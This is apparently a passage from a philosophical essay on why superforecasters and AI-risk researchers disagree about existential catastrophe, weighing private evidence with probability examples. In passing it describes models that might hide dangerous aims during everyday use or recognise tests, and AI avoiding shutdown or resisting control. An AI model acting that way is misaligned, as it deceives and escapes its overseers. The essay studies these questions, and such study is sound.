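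They were estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, but the arguments were not the only reason. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

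Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

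The groups differed more about the long run, and in how they reasoned. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The Institute wonders how much such beliefs come from explicit arguments, from "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" or from influences unrelated to evidence.

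A worldview that is hard to articulate might contain private evidence, but the failure to converge doesn't show that it does. Lewis and van Inwagen failed to converge too, and habit or temperament could have produced the same result. The Institute saw some signs of a difference in temperament. The sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests that they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers of its report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. If openness makes people find AI catastrophe plausible whether or not it is coming, their finding it plausible is not evidence that it is coming.

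### Whether the two sides are peers

To judge the risk well, a person would need to know about machine learning, forecasting and some philosophy, such as whether high intelligence is compatible with any goal. Hardly anyone is excellent at all three. Field found that 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs would pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals were. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, while the most worried were slightly less familiar with technical concepts in machine learning.

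A concerned researcher could reasonably use the first of these findings against a critic who has never encountered the arguments. This symmetry-breaker is public, because the critic can check what he has read. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so their knowledge may result from their concern. The symmetry-breaker also doesn't work against the sceptics of 2023, who had spent weeks on the arguments and could explain them.

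Most of those sceptics were superforecasters, which gave them a public advantage of their own. But a record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to a question about 2100, and it doesn't always set superforecasters apart on AI. In the 2026 survey, both groups forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, a model from the AI company Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so both groups probably guessed too low by about the same amount.

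The two sides disagree about many connected questions, as Ann and Beth do about abortion, so someone might deny that they are peers. In Field's clusters, for example, people who think we can simply turn AIs off also tend to think that AIs will have no goals of their own and that the risks are overstated. But the groups in the 2023 project had more in common than Ann and Beth, which leaves them plenty of shared ground from which to judge each other's competence. Both thought there was about a 90 percent chance of powerful AI by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years.

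So in the best-informed version of the dispute, neither side has a clear reason to think it is better placed overall. They are like the birdwatchers who know that one of them may be better but not which one. Any advantage would have to come from evidence that doesn't show up in what people have read or how well they have forecast.

### A sense of how powerful optimisers behave

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence comes fairly close to appealing to such evidence. Its author, who is worried about existential risk from AI, compares science to a court, which makes jurors disregard good evidence, such as the fact that the defendant seems shifty. Science has similarly strict rules about what counts as evidence, which can make it slow. For example, the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. The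 author adds that "we're never going to agree on subtle questions of priors".

This isn't a claim to private evidence, since Arrhenius published his estimate and the arguments about superintelligent AI that the author calls speculative are also public. The author is sympathetic to strict scientific rules and hopes that researchers can build a consensus about AI. But the post raises the possibility that a person's confidence rests partly on good evidence that she can't get others to accept.

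Suppose Hanna, a safety researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, makes the stronger claim. She says that after years of thinking about optimisers (systems that search for the most effective way to reach a goal), she can simply see that a sufficiently powerful one would resist human control, though she can't fully explain how she sees it.

If this sense is only her impression that the argument for instrumental convergence is a good one, she has already counted that argument and shouldn't count it again. But she may also have watched hundreds of simple programs exploit loopholes that their designers overlooked. That would give her some real evidence even if she has forgotten most of the details, much like the historian who has read about a war for thirty years. She can't have observed an AI far more capable than people, however, so she is extrapolating from much weaker systems.

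Her sense also bears on only part of the disputed claim. According to the Institute, the groups in 2023 disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Suppose catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 50 percent chance given that the earlier ones have. The total risk is then about 6 percent. If Hanna's insight raises only the chance of dangerous goals, from 50 to 90 percent, the total rises to about 11 percent. Even certainty about dangerous goals would only double the original risk. An insight into how optimisers behave could therefore justify a noticeable difference between Hanna's estimate and her opponent's, but not one nearly as large as 20 percent versus 0.12 percent, unless it also bore on the other steps.

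Both sides probably have private evidence. A sceptic who has seen many elaborate theories fail may have a sense, equally hard to put into words, that arguments like Hanna's go wrong somewhere in the middle.

### Hands-on feel for models

People who train or use AI models every day often develop a feel for them, which can make them more or less worried about catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning dangerous aims that nobody has detected. A company can document that kind of experience, and the report also relies on formal tests. But an engineer at such a company might also have a sense she can't put into words that the models are basically trustworthy.

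Her feel for the models could be excellent evidence about some things, such as how a new model will respond to unusual instructions. Her colleagues can check those predictions against what happens, as they could with the golf caddy. If she has predicted well, a forecaster who has hardly used the model should accept her prediction about what it will do next week, even if she can't say why she expects it.

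A model's good behaviour in her daily work is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a model with dangerous aims might behave well for as long as that served its purposes. Suppose a safe model would always behave well in her work, and a dangerous one would have a 50 percent chance of hiding its aims the whole time. Years of good behaviour would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety, which would raise a credence in safety from 50 percent to 67 percent. Another year would add very little, since a model that has hidden its aims so far would probably go on hiding them. Anthropic lists related worries among the limitations of its assessment. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger.

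The engineer may have private evidence that a forecaster who has never worked with the models lacks. But safety researchers also work with models every day, and some may come away uneasy. If an uneasy researcher and a reassured engineer are equally good at predicting what models do, each has reason to discount the unease or reassurance that remains.

Evidence that a company withholds poses a different problem from the feel behind an engineer's conclusion about a model, because somebody could release the evidence for others to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's internal version of the report for METR. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review, but they reported that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In *Independent Assessment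 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and another reviewer with access could check how METR had interpreted it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should have to rely as little as possible on the evaluators' judgement on hard questions. The scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views, which would also let them find out which evaluators are good. By this standard, an intuition that an engineer can't put into words is a poor basis for public decisions, though it may still be a reasonable basis for some of her own beliefs. She could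 make it more useful to others by writing down her predictions before each new model arrives.

### A forecaster's sense of base rates

One of the sceptics in the 2023 project described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". This sounds like a quick impression, but the participant didn't claim to have evidence that others lacked. Suppose that Marcus, a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.12 percent, does claim to have such evidence. He says that thousands of forecasts have given him a sense of how rarely predictions of sudden, world-changing events come true (their base rate), but that he can't turn this sense into an argument that would persuade Hanna.

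Marcus has some evidence. His public record shows that he judges likelihood better than most people. But even a very long record is little evidence of whether his smallest probabilities are accurate. Suppose he has given a 0.1 percent chance to each of 100 independent events, and none of them has happened. The chance of this was 90 percent if his forecasts were right, and still 37 percent if such events in fact happen 1 percent of the time. His perfect record therefore favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by a ratio of only about 2.5.

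The record would be overwhelming evidence against someone who had given all those events a 20 percent chance. Hanna can accept this but deny that an AI catastrophe belongs on the same list. Her own base rate comes from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Marcus may reply that choosing the right comparison is part of a forecaster's skill, and his record does give him some credibility here. But he acquired that skill on questions about elections, wars and prices, where there are many earlier cases to learn from. He has never had to forecast the arrival of something more intelligent than people, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never add to anyone's record, because the forecaster would be dead.

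### When each side makes the other's claim

Hanna can say that Marcus would be more worried if he understood optimisers as she does, and Marcus can say that Hanna would be less worried if she had watched as many alarming predictions fail as he has. Both may be sincere and partly right. But neither can examine the other's evidence, and neither has good reason to think it is worse than their own, so Feldman's argument applies to them as it does to Peter and David.

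Averaging their estimates would take both to about 10 percent. Hanna would halve her estimate, while Marcus would multiply his by more than 80, which he might fairly regard as an uneven compromise. Treating their private evidence as independent signals gives a different answer, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is given the public arguments alone.

| Risk on the public arguments alone | What Hanna's private evidence must do to the odds to justify 20% | What Marcus's must do to justify 0.12% | Combined estimate |
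|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | multiply them by 25 | divide them by 8 | 2.9% |
| 5% | multiply them by 5 | divide them by 44 | 0.6% |
| 10% | multiply them by 2 | divide them by 92 | 0.3% |

The combined estimates assume that Marcus and Hanna have each judged the strength of their private evidence correctly. Marcus divides the odds by 44 and Hanna multiplies them by 25, but neither has a record on comparable questions that could support such a large adjustment. If both discount their private evidence heavily, both should end up much closer to whatever the public arguments support.

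They disagree about that as well. Hanna gives weight to long theoretical arguments and Marcus doesn't, so they would fill in the first column of the table differently. Counting allies won't help them much either, because many of Hanna's may have learned to think about AI in the same few places, and many of Marcus's may have picked up their habits in the same forecasting tournaments.

In 2023, both sides named public evidence that would change how worried they were. The sceptics would worry more if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world, and the concerned participants would worry less if years passed without such demonstrations. In September 2026, Cotra wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents involving misaligned models. Hanna and Marcus can read the same accounts of these incidents,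 though they may well disagree about how much the incidents show.
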